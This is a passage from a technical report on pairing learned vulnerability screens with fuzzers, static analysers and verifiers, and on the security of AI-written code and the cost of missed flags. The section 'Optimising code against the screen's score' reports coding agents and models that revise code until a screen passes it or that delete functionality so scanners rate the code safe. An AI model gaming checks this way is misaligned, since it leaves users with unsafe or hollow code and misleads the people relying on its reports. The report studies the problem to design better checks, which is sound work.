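Xue and colleagues measured how many flaws the fuzzer missed when it skipped contracts the classifier had not flagged. They gave the fuzzer up to 180 seconds for each flagged contract and varied the time limit for the others. When it skipped the others entirely, it found 111 of 134 reentrancy flaws and 13 of 20 delegatecall flaws. It therefore missed 17% and 35%, much more than the 5% one would expect from a recall of 95%.

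When the fuzzer instead spent up to 30 seconds on each unflagged contract, it missed only two reentrancy flaws and no delegatecall flaws, but this saves less time. If almost all contracts are harmless and the fuzzer always uses its full time limit, skipping four fifths of them saves 80% of the time. Giving those contracts 30 seconds each saves two thirds, with an average of 60 seconds per contract.

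The short run may have contributed more to the result than the classifier did. Most flaws turned up within the first 30 seconds, so a 30-second limit for every contract might have found nearly as many in half the time. Testing that limit on all contracts would separate the two effects.

With a sound checker, this arrangement would amount to the short first check suggested earlier. Any remaining misses would be in functions that are both unflagged and slow to check.

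The paper's headline saving comes from a different experiment, which compared the complete xFuzz system with sFuzz, the fuzzer it builds on:

| Reentrancy | sFuzz | xFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Running the classifier | none | 631 minutes |
| Searching for vulnerable paths | 21,930 minutes | 3,621 minutes |
| Fuzzing | 54 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Total | 21,984 minutes | 4,338 minutes |

The complete xFuzz system took about 80% less time, and in the main evaluation it also found more flaws. But xFuzz filters functions and also ranks the remaining paths by how easy they appear to reach, so the saving can't be attributed to the classifier alone. The classifier takes about 15% of the total time.

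In xFuzz, the check after the learned filter is a fuzzer, so a clean run does not prove that a contract is free of flaws. Xue and colleagues attribute most of xFuzz's misses in the main evaluation to conditions that the fuzzer could not satisfy. A sound checker would either find those flaws or end undecided, so the only remaining misses would be the filter's.

### Analysing some loops less carefully

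Heo, Oh and Yi, in *Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis*, put the filter inside the analyser. Their tool still reads the whole program, but a classifier selects which loops and library calls the tool handles carefully.

The analyser tracks the range of each variable, as in the range analysis described earlier. Suppose a loop increases `i` until it reaches a size that the user supplies, and the program then reads `str[i]`. A careful analysis finds that `i` could be any non-negative number and correctly reports a possible overflow. If the analyser processes the loop body only once as a shortcut, it misses the bug.

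The shortcut helps with other loops. When a loop walks along a fixed string and stops at the end, the range for `i` is again unlimited, because a range can't represent the condition "stop at this character". The careful analysis then raises a false alarm, which the shortcut avoids.

Heo and colleagues trained the classifier on programs with known bugs. They applied the shortcut to one loop or library call at a time and reran the analysis. If it found as many real bugs as before and raised fewer false alarms, they labelled that loop or call harmless. The classifier learned what harmless cases have in common from 37 features, such as whether the loop condition depends on outside input. It marks anything unlike those cases for careful analysis.

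They tested it on 23 programs with 138 known buffer overflows, and on 13 programs with 106 known format-string bugs, in which unchecked user input controls how a function such as `printf` formats its output. They analysed each program with a classifier trained on the others.

| Treatment of loops and library calls | Buffer overflows found | False alarms | Time | Format-string bugs found | False alarms |
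|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 118 | 677 | 42.1 s | 106 | 273 |
| Classifier chooses | 100 | 264 | 33.8 s | 92 | 28 |
| All shortcuts | 33 | 104 | 27.7 s | 16 | 5 |

In the buffer-overflow analysis, the classifier cut running time by 20% but missed 15% of the overflows that the careful analysis found. Taking every shortcut would have saved only 34% of the time, so there was little time to gain. For format-string bugs, the shortcuts apply only to library calls. The main benefit of the classifier was fewer false alarms.

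The totals understate the losses because the version with the classifier found four bugs in one program, ncompress, that the careful version had not. Counted program by program, the classifier lost at least 22 of the original 118 bugs, or 19%. A single program, sdop, contains 65 of the 106 format-string bugs, and the classifier kept all 65. In the other twelve programs it lost 14 of 41, or 34%.

Still, the classifier did better than chance. In a separate comparison, it found 96 buffer overflows, while choosing the same share of loops and calls at random found 79 on average. Both methods raised almost the same number of false alarms.

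Heo and colleagues argue that the losses matter less than they seem, because most missed bugs have the same cause as a bug that the tool did report. In the program man, for instance, one loop can write past the end of a string, and a later loop then reads past it. The tool misses the second error, but fixing the first removes both. The argument doesn't apply to pal, a program with three known format-string bugs, because the version with the classifier found none of them and a programmer would have had no related alarm to follow.

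Even the careful version is unsound. It ignores some complex operations, hides alarms that are unlikely to be real, and misses 20 of the 138 known buffer overflows. The experiment therefore measures how many more bugs a learned filter causes an already unsound analyser to miss.

### Pruning facts before a proof

LeanGuard, from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, joins a language model to the proof assistant Lean. It examines one C or C++ function at a time for one chosen type of weakness:

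1. An ordinary program lists the dangerous operations in the function and the checks that might make them safe.
2. A language model proposes changes to the list, removing entries that look irrelevant and adding missing ones.
3. A set of fixed rules accepts or rejects those changes, then pairs each dangerous operation with the checks that could protect it.
4. Lean tries to prove that every dangerous operation on the list has a suitable check.
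5. If Lean and the language model disagree, the system may ask the model once more. It then weighs both verdicts to reach a final decision.

During step 2, the language model can hide a bug. Suppose the list for the faulty `put` contains the write to `a[i]`, and the model removes that entry. Lean then has nothing to prove and reports the function safe. If the model also calls the function safe, the two verdicts agree and the system accepts the function.

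The rules in step 3 guard against some of these mistakes. The model can't invent a check, because every addition must match a real line of code. It also can't remove an entry that matches a list of known risky patterns, such as a call that frees memory.

The second rule kept LeanGuard from missing a flaw in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code, where a function keeps using an object after a call that may have invalidated it. The language model labeled the later use safe and proposed removing it from the list, but the rule blocked the removal because the use matched a risky pattern. Lean could not find a check that protected the object, and LeanGuard correctly reported the flaw.

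LeanGuard can override Lean and call a function safe if the only unproved operations match patterns that usually turn out to be harmless. Lean also never reads the C code. It proves only that the entries on the list are consistent with one another, so an operation missing from the list in step 1 is never checked unless the language model adds it.

The evaluation used 801 functions, about half of them vulnerable. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran on its own, inside Codex, and inside Claude Code, and the ranges below cover all three set-ups. The last column was calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

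| Weakness | Recall without LeanGuard | Recall with LeanGuard | Safe functions that LeanGuard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer use | 72–74% | 84–89% | 55–79% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 64–74% | 78–85% | 51–58% |
| Buffer overflow | 58–60% | 65–71% | 24–39% |
| Use of freed memory | 26–48% | 39–57% | 11–14% |
| Freeing memory twice | 21–30% | 38–55% | 11–20% |

LeanGuard raised recall in every case, but it still missed between 11% and 62% of the vulnerable functions. Its recall was highest for the weaknesses where it also flagged more than half of the safe functions. The results for null pointers, buffer overflows and use of freed memory are the best of three runs.

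Zhao and colleagues don't separate the bugs lost to wrong removals from those lost for other reasons. Their closest test removed step 1 and let the language model pick out the operations and checks from the source code. For use of freed memory, with Claude Code, recall was 70% in this test and 57% with the full system, while precision was 58% and 80%. So working from the extracted list removed many false alarms but also some real bugs.

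The pruning is meant to reduce noise, so no time saving offsets these misses. LeanGuard takes 37 to 276 seconds per function, which is too slow for screening code before a 100-second check.

### Dismissing alarms after the check

Some teams reverse the order by running a static analyser on all the code and then using a model to dismiss the alarms it classifies as false. This saves people's time rather than machine time, but if the model dismisses an alarm about a real bug, the bug is missed.

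*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at the technology company Tencent. The dataset has 433 alarms from the company's own analyser, of which 105 were real bugs and 328 were false. Developers review every alarm, and a second person reviews any that the developers consider false. Each review takes about 10 minutes.

The best method tested, LLM4PFA, asks a language model whether the program can reach the reported error, using conditions that static analysis extracts from the code. With four different models, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also dismissed 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs (12% to 25%). Checking each alarm took 13 to 58 seconds and cost at most 12 cents.

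LineVul, the best detector in Camporese and Massacci's calculation, did far worse here. Without retraining on Tencent's code, it classified all 433 alarms as false. It was 76% accurate but missed every real bug among them.

*Memoir*, a similar system, learns from alarms people have already dismissed. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) report that it identified every false alarm in a test set from public Java projects but kept only three of the six real vulnerabilities. Six vulnerabilities are too few to reliably estimate how often it discards real ones.

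Their larger trial at Tencent is more worrying. For one analyser, XCheck, Memoir reduced false alarms from 149 to 8, and precision rose from 65% to 85%. By those figures, there were about 277 real alerts before filtering and only about 45 afterwards. Unless the two precision figures describe different sets of alerts, Memoir dismissed more than 80% of the real ones. Guan and colleagues caution that fewer false alarms and higher precision don't establish that Memoir kept the real vulnerabilities.

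At Tencent's review times, reviewing all 433 alarms by hand would take about 127 hours, if real bugs need one review and false alarms need two. With the model DeepSeek-R1, LLM4PFA would leave 90 real bugs and about 16 false alarms, which would take about 20 hours to review. The team would save about 107 hours but miss 15 real bugs.

Du and colleagues suggest that the method could replace at least one round of review. If it replaced only one, a person would still review each of the roughly 327 dismissed alarms once, which would add 55 hours and bring the total to about 75 hours. The team would still save 41% of the original time and have a chance to catch the 15 bugs.

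## Does a screen work as well on code written by an AI system?

Researchers have measured recall mostly on code written by people, but in the screen-then-verify design a coding agent writes the code. The expected share of missed functions is p × (1 − r), where p is the prevalence and r is the recall, and a change of author could affect both.

### How much AI-written code is unsafe?

The largest early measurements come from FormAI, part of SecureFalcon's training data. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) covers 112,000 C programs that GPT-3.5 wrote, and ESBMC found flaws in 51.24% of them. In *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues expanded the collection to 331,000 programs from nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro 1.0, and ran ESBMC without a fixed loop bound. At least 62.07% of the programs were vulnerable, and vulnerability rates differed little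 between models.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. A single flaw was enough to label a program vulnerable. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program that reads two integers and adds them. ESBMC reported a possible overflow in the addition and a buffer overflow in each of the two calls that read the input. The addition can overflow, but a call that stores one integer in an integer variable doesn't normally write outside it, so some of the labels may be too strict.

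Most of the 2026 studies use tasks that invite security mistakes, and the rates of these mistakes are still high. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gave 26 such Python tasks to four Claude models and scanned the results with CodeQL and Bandit. The scanners flagged nothing in 54% of the programs from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, 35% from Sonnet 5 and 31% from Haiku 4.5. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 186 tasks in Python projects. Averaged over three agent set-ups, GPT-5.4's patches met the benchmark's functional standard on 69% of tasks but its security standard on only 20%.

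Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 outputs from seven models, and say a solver proved 1,055 of them exploitable. These proofs establish less than a sound checker's would. The tool, which their company develops, looks for risky patterns such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` with no overflow check, then uses the solver to test whether any 32-bit `n` makes the multiplication overflow. This doesn't show that the program can ever receive such an `n`. In addition, on most 64-bit systems C does this multiplication in 64 bits, which a positive 32-bit `n` can't overflow.

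Code from ordinary projects has a much lower rate of vulnerable functions. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from GitHub commits that credit an AI tool, most often Claude Code. It labelled a function vulnerable if at least two of three pattern-based tools flagged it, and 7.2% of the functions met that test. The tools mostly look for calls to risky functions, so the labels may count safe calls as vulnerable and miss flaws that match no pattern. One of the three, Semgrep, flagged fixed code as often as vulnerable code in the test by Tang's group.

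At a prevalence of 7.2%, the screen in the running example would miss 72 functions instead of 20. It would also flag 15.8% of all functions instead of 11.6%, which would raise the total time from 126,000 to 167,600 seconds.

### Human and AI solutions to the same tasks

None of those rates has a human baseline. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) provides one using VulBench-CPP, a set of 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695. The researchers checked the programs with the tasks' own tests, static analysis, sanitizers and ESBMC.

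| Check | AI-written programs | Human-written programs | Adjusted odds ratio, AI to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 19% | 75% | not given |
| Flagged by the static analyser cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| Flagged by sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| Flagged by ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the check is more likely to flag AI-written code than human code. Before adjustment, the sanitizers flagged AI-written code 3.6 times as often. The odds ratio of 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03) adjusts for the AI-written programs' higher rate of test failures and for the resemblance between solutions to the same task. Integer overflows were about eight times as frequent in AI-written programs, and heap buffer overflows, which run past the end of dynamically allocated memory, were about ten times as frequent. Out-of-bounds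 reads were more common in human code.

ESBMC gave the opposite result, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.61 to 0.92). One reason may be that it tries every possible input, including ones the contest rules exclude. Sanitizers catch only errors that occur on the test inputs. In one program, ESBMC found an overflow that occurs only if the number of items is −2,147,483,648. Arithmetic overflow accounts for 1,261 of its 2,058 reported violations. So whether AI-written code looks safer or less safe than human code depends partly on which inputs the specification allows.

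The two methods also flagged mostly different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Both flagged only 120 of the 1,817 programs that either method flagged, a Jaccard similarity of 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement. ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged. It passed the other 99, but it had unrolled each loop only ten times, with unwinding assertions off. One of the 99 has a counter that overflows after about two billion iterations.

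ESBMC decided only 3,559 of the 8,918 programs (40%). It ran out of time on 3,036 and could not parse 2,315. The running example assumes that every check reaches a decision, but at ESBMC's rate about 700 of the 1,160 flagged functions would remain undecided.

Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about frontier models, and short contest programs differ from production code. The comparison also favours people, because the contest had already accepted the human programs, whereas the models' programs were first attempts. Among programs that passed all their tests, the sanitizers flagged 1.8% of the AI-written ones and 3.6% of the human ones. These groups are small and the AI-written one is highly selected, but an agent that tests its code before submitting it may do better than the headline figures.

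### Why recall may change with the author

Recall is an average over the kinds of flaw in the test code, so it changes with their mix. In VulBench-CPP, out-of-bounds reads make up 56% of the sanitizer findings in human code but only 8% in AI-written code. A screen that catches 95% of out-of-bounds reads and 60% of everything else would have a recall of 79% on the human mix and 63% on the AI mix.

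AI-written code also differs in style. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that code from three language models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code, yet contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. The groups led by Bian and Weissberg found that detectors tend to associate long or complex functions with vulnerability. Detectors may therefore score short, simple, unsafe functions too low.

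Even a single line can affect whether a tool can analyze a program. In VulBench-CPP, 84% of the human programs include a catch-all header file that ESBMC can't parse, and none of Gemma's do. ESBMC at first decided only 7% of the human programs. After Mahmud and colleagues replaced the line that includes the header and made two other edits that don't change what the programs do, it decided 59%. A parsing failure is visible, but if an unfamiliar coding habit lowers a learned screen's score, the function passes without an alert.

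Training labels are also a problem. Datasets such as PrimeVul consist of flaws that people noticed and fixed, and an agent's typical mistakes may be rare among them. Code that an agent has just written has no history of fixes to provide new labels. A sound checker could label the code instead, but with the drawbacks already noted for SecureFalcon.

### A direct test

*Data and Context Matter* (2025) trained two detectors on 189,330 functions from human-written projects, then tested them on several kinds of new code. One test set had 300 samples generated by Claude, half of them vulnerable, with labels checked by three security experts. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

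| Detector | Recall on PrimeVul | False positive rate on PrimeVul | Recall on Claude's code | False positive rate on Claude's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 87% | 13% | 10.3% | 9% |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 91.3% | 14% | 50% | 4% |

With its rates on Claude's code, CodeBERT would miss 179 of the 200 unsafe functions in the running example, compared with 182 if the same number of functions were skipped at random. UniXcoder-Base-Nine would miss 100, compared with 189 at random, so it still separates safe from unsafe code. Its false positive rate fell along with its recall, which suggests that it gives Claude's code lower scores in general. A team could recover some recall by lowering the threshold for AI-written code, but it would then have to run more checks.

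This is strong evidence that recall can collapse, but weak evidence of how far it would fall in practice. The test set is small, and the researchers had Claude produce vulnerable samples, which may differ from the mistakes an agent makes in ordinary work. Some of the drop may also be due to something other than AI authorship, since UniXcoder-Base-Nine's recall was 64% on recent Linux code, which people wrote.

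Farhad and Dass propose using their dataset for larger tests of the same question. Its labels limit what such a test could show, because a detector could score well just by reproducing the results of the three pattern-based tools.

### Shared blind spots

A team might use a language model as the screen, perhaps one from the same family as the coding agent. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, but concedes that a reviewer from the same family as the coding agent may overlook the kinds of flaw that models in that family tend to write. It recommends specialised security models for the final decision.

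Suppose an agent writes 2,000 unsafe functions, then reviews its own work and fixes 1,800 of them, leaving 200 for the screen. An unrelated screen with 90% recall would miss 20, as in the running example. In the extreme case where the screen is the same model and makes the same judgements, it would miss all 200, because the agent has already fixed every flaw the model can detect.

Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the screen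 from a rival company may therefore not make it independent of the model that wrote the code.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found overlapping errors in code as well. Five agent systems, running models from several companies, produced 48 programs in three languages from one specification. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Diversity still helped, as taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

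Neither study tested reviewers looking for security flaws. Blain and Noiseux came closer by giving each of 89 flawed programs back to whichever of five models had written it. The models recognised 70 as flawed and missed 19 (21%). Recognition ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. No model reviewed another model's code, so it is unclear whether an outside reviewer would have missed fewer. The test also included no safe programs, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

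### Optimising code against the screen's score

Recall can also fall when the agent uses the screen's output to revise its code. Suppose an agent keeps rewriting an unsafe function until the screen passes it, and each version that is still unsafe has an independent 10% chance of passing. Over ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent stops at the first version that passes.

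Le and colleagues measured how much different kinds of feedback improve code security. GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to the tasks in CWEval, a small security benchmark, and revised them over five rounds with feedback from one of four sources. Hidden tests checked whether the programs worked and were secure. The table shows the change between the first and last rounds, in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs that the source rated secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
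|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Tests from an attacking model | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

The language model that reads the code most resembles a screen. Its approval rose, but results on the hidden tests did not improve. FALCON, the researchers' own system, runs attacks against the program and judges what happens. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 88% of the time from records of running programs, but only 61% of the time from source code.

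The same problem arose when security scores served as training rewards. Models learned to satisfy a static analyser and a learned security scorer, but did better on held-out tests when the reward came from FALCON. Combining FALCON with either of the other two worked better still, so the learned score carried some useful information.

The easiest way for a model to avoid writing unsafe code is to write less code. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) examined four techniques for making models write safer programs. The techniques often removed the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, only the imports and the function's declaration remained, which a security scanner would pass. These were older and mostly small models, but the incentive to write less code remains. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning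 with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes training that uses a learned detector as the reward. It adds a second reward for keeping the length and structure of the original program, because the detector would always rate empty code as safe.

Feedback from a model sometimes helps. In one of Surikov's experiments, Claude models revised their code using a second model's comments, without access to the scanners' results, and findings from CodeQL and Bandit fell by 42% on average. But the experiment had no functional tests, so some of the improvement may have come from deleted features. Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of the revisions also introduced a new type of finding, which is another reason to send every revised version of a flagged function to the checker.

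The pipeline described at the start of the report avoids some of this pressure, because the agent receives counterexamples from the checker and doesn't need to see the screen's score. A sound checker won't accept code that breaks the property, however the agent rewrites it, but the agent can still exploit a weak specification. Hiding the score offers less protection if an agent has its own reasons to write bad code.

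## What does a missed flag cost when an AI system wrote the code?

The earlier cost condition has no term for a miss. Let q be the chance that an unflagged function is unsafe, c the cost of checking it, and L the average loss that a miss causes and a check would have prevented. Skipping the check saves c every time and loses q·L on average, so a team should still check an unflagged function when

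q·L > c, or L > c/q

In the running example, q is 20 in 8,840, or about 0.23%, so skipping saves money only if an average miss costs less than running 442 checks. At 8 cents per core-hour, a 100-second check costs 0.22 cents, and 442 of them cost 98 cents.

The table shows how that limit moves with rates from earlier sections.

| Assumption | Break-even loss, in checks | In machine time |
|---|---|---|
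| Running example | 442 | $0.98 |
| Prevalence of 7.2%, as in LLMVul | 117 | $0.26 |
| Recall of 50% and false positive rate of 4%, as for UniXcoder-Base-Nine on Claude's code | 95 | $0.21 |
| Only 40% of checks reach a decision, as with ESBMC on contest programs | 1,105 | $2.46 |

The last row assumes that the team accepts undecided functions anyway, and that the checker decides safe and unsafe functions equally often.

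Unlike the time condition, the same inequality can be used to set the threshold. The figure of 20 in 8,840 is an average, and a function that scores just under the threshold is probably riskier than one that scores near zero. The team should therefore check every function whose own chance of being unsafe exceeds c/L. If a miss costs $10, c/L is 1 in 4,500, and few screens produce scores reliable enough to use as probabilities that small.

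### A throwaway script and a network-facing parser

Suppose an agent writes a script to convert one file on a programmer's own computer, and the programmer then deletes the script. No published loss figure fits this case, but if a missed flaw has a 5% chance of spoiling the run and a spoiled run wastes ten minutes at $60 an hour, the expected loss is 50 cents per miss. That is below 98 cents, so the team can skip the check.

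A parser that reads data from the internet is different, because strangers choose its input. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million. The figure comes from 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*. Most flaws never lead to a breach, though. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports Google's finding that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. (Its resemblance to q is a coincidence.)

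| | Throwaway script | Network-facing parser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a miss leads to the loss | 5% (assumed) | 0.23% |
| Size of the loss | $10 (assumed) | $4.99 million |
| Expected loss per miss | $0.50 | about $11,500 |
| Expected loss per unflagged function | 0.11 cents | about $26 |
| Machine time for one check | 0.22 cents | 0.22 cents |

The parser estimate is crude. IBM's average covers breaches of every kind, including ones that begin with a deceived employee, and its sample includes only organisations that had a breach. A published vulnerability may also differ from an undiscovered slip in one company's code. For example, the vulnerability may be in a product with thousands of users, so that one exploited flaw causes many breaches. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because with a loss of $4.99 million, skipping the check would save money only if fewer than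 about 1 in 5 million misses led to a breach.

The cost of people's time can reverse this result. If someone must spend a minute per function writing assumptions for the checker, a check costs about $1 instead of 0.22 cents, and the break-even loss rises to about $442. For the parser, checking an unflagged function is worthwhile if it takes a person less than about 26 minutes. A team that needs an hour per function could reasonably skip some unflagged functions, which would save specification work rather than a meaningful amount of checker running time.

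### More code, and the same flaws in it

AI authorship increases the amount of code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. Greater volume alone raises the number of misses, from 20 in 10,000 functions to 2,000 in a million, but it doesn't change the break-even point because the cost of checking grows in proportion.

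The break-even point moves when the misses are similar. Suppose outsiders have a 1% chance of discovering any one missed flaw. If the 20 misses are all different, outsiders learn of 0.2 flaws on average. If the 20 are copies of one flaw, and each copy gives outsiders a separate chance to discover it, there is an 18% chance that somebody finds it. Finding it exposes all 20 copies, so outsiders learn of 3.6 on average, which makes each miss 18 times as costly.

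There is good evidence that models repeat the same flaws across programs. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, studied 1,050 programs from six models. For each model, they built a table linking visible features of a web application, such as a login form, to the flaws the model tends to write in the code behind them. They used the tables to predict flaws in new applications without looking at the source code. At least one prediction matched a CodeQL finding in 69.4% of the applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. For Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%.

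The tables still worked on kinds of application that the researchers had left out when building them, which suggests that the flaws depend more on how a model tends to write code than on the task. A match is only a scanner finding, not a working attack, but a manual audit confirmed 82% of the CodeQL findings and 74% of the Semgrep findings as insecure patterns. Even so, an attacker who can't get the source code, and so can't run a checker on the functions a team skipped, could make a good guess at what is wrong with them.

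Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts for small automation tools, and only three of the vulnerabilities it found appeared in just one model's code. For example, every script that watched a folder mishandled symbolic links, whichever model wrote it.

Agents can also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun's group removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred, then asked agents to write it again. Each task had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one and mostly insecure in the other. In the secure version, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts built successfully and avoided the known flaw, compared with 42% in the insecure version. The average gap across five models was 35.4 percentage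 points. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The agents had therefore written many flaws that they were able to recognise.

Agents may therefore copy a missed function. If each unsafe function, copies included, leads to an average of 0.5 more, and the screen passes the copies as it passed the originals, the 20 misses eventually become 40 (20 + 10 + 5 + ...). The rate of 0.5 is an assumption, and Sun and colleagues chose tasks for which similar code existed, so ordinary work may offer fewer chances to copy. In their other experiment, agents wrote a new web service alongside unrelated ones. Insecure existing services lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing services.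 Secure ones raised it by 4.4 points, so repairing a function may also improve code that agents write later.

*SoK* (2025) describes an earlier test with a different result. Showing six models a vulnerable function as an example raised the rate at which they reproduced the vulnerability by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. A single example in a prompt influences a model less than a project that an agent explores and has to fit its code into, which probably explains much of the difference.

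### Fewer reviewers and better-equipped attackers

If a human reviewer later caught half of the misses, the average loss would halve and the break-even would double to 884 checks. AI-written code often has no such reviewer. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI tools had written at least 90% of the code. The median application had 8,254 lines, and the median time from first to last commit was 8.4 days. Deng and colleagues infer that thorough human review before release is unlikely, though they did not observe whether anyone read the code.

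Even when people review AI-written code, they can let flaws through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers accepted many AI-written security patches despite their flaws. For such code, the screen may be the last check on a function before release.

AI is making it easier to find and exploit flaws. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. The code targeted a popular web-based administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The criminals planned to use the code on a large scale, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered.

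Markovic reports that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over the same eight months, so the exploited share stayed small. Attackers also exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities that AI had discovered, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A team that uses today's exploitation rate to estimate how much a missed flag matters assumes that attackers won't improve during the years the code stays in use.

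deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, once developers build these abilities into their own work, but warns of a risky period before then. Leaving code unchecked because a screen passed it prolongs that period for the code concerned.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

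Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code by March 24, 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly number rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

Vibe Security Radar works backwards from the repair:

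1. It collects public security advisories and looks for the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed each flaw.
2. It uses `git blame`, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines.
3. It searches that commit for signs of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address.
4. A language model studies the fix and judges whether the AI-marked commit really caused the flaw.

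The method misses many cases. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories scanned had a fix to start from, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) explains that many agents leave no mark. Farhad and Dass found AI marks on just 2.2% of the 321,000 commits they scanned. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the Georgia Tech group could confirm only about 20.

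The 78 are therefore a lower bound, and dividing them by 46,831 would not measure how safe AI-written code is. The rise since January could reflect heavier use of the tools that leave marks. Raw totals from vulnerability databases would be a poor substitute. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 54 of 55 entries from one repository described flaws that an AI system had invented. A count that starts from fixes should exclude most such entries.

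The traced flaws include command injection, authentication bypass and servers tricked into making requests for an attacker. A checker for out-of-bounds writes would have found none of these, whether or not a screen ran first. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written codebase can search for it in thousands of others.

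### Reasons to worry less

Repetition also helps defenders, because if the checker finds a flaw in one flagged function, the team can search the unflagged ones for the same pattern. AI can then do much of the repair. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) identified 448 reviewed security advisories, in 183 repositories, with fixes directly attributed to coding agents. Nearly all date from 2026.

Cheap repair lowers the part of L that a team spends on fixing a flaw later. It does not reduce the damage done before anyone finds the flaw, which makes up almost all of the loss in the parser example. Once a fix is published, users also have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to turn patches into attacks on systems that have not installed them. Markovic describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that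 an AI research agent discovered and attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure.

Many defects are also unreachable or harmless. Deng and colleagues had AI auditors examine 200 of their applications that were live on the internet, which produced 2,125 distinct candidate flaws. Of these, 1,186 (56%) remained after an agent tried to exploit each one and two researchers reviewed the survivors. If only 56% of the misses in the running example could do any harm, the break-even would rise from 442 checks to about 790, or $1.76 of machine time. The parser calculation already includes a much larger discount, the assumption that more than 99% of misses cause no loss.

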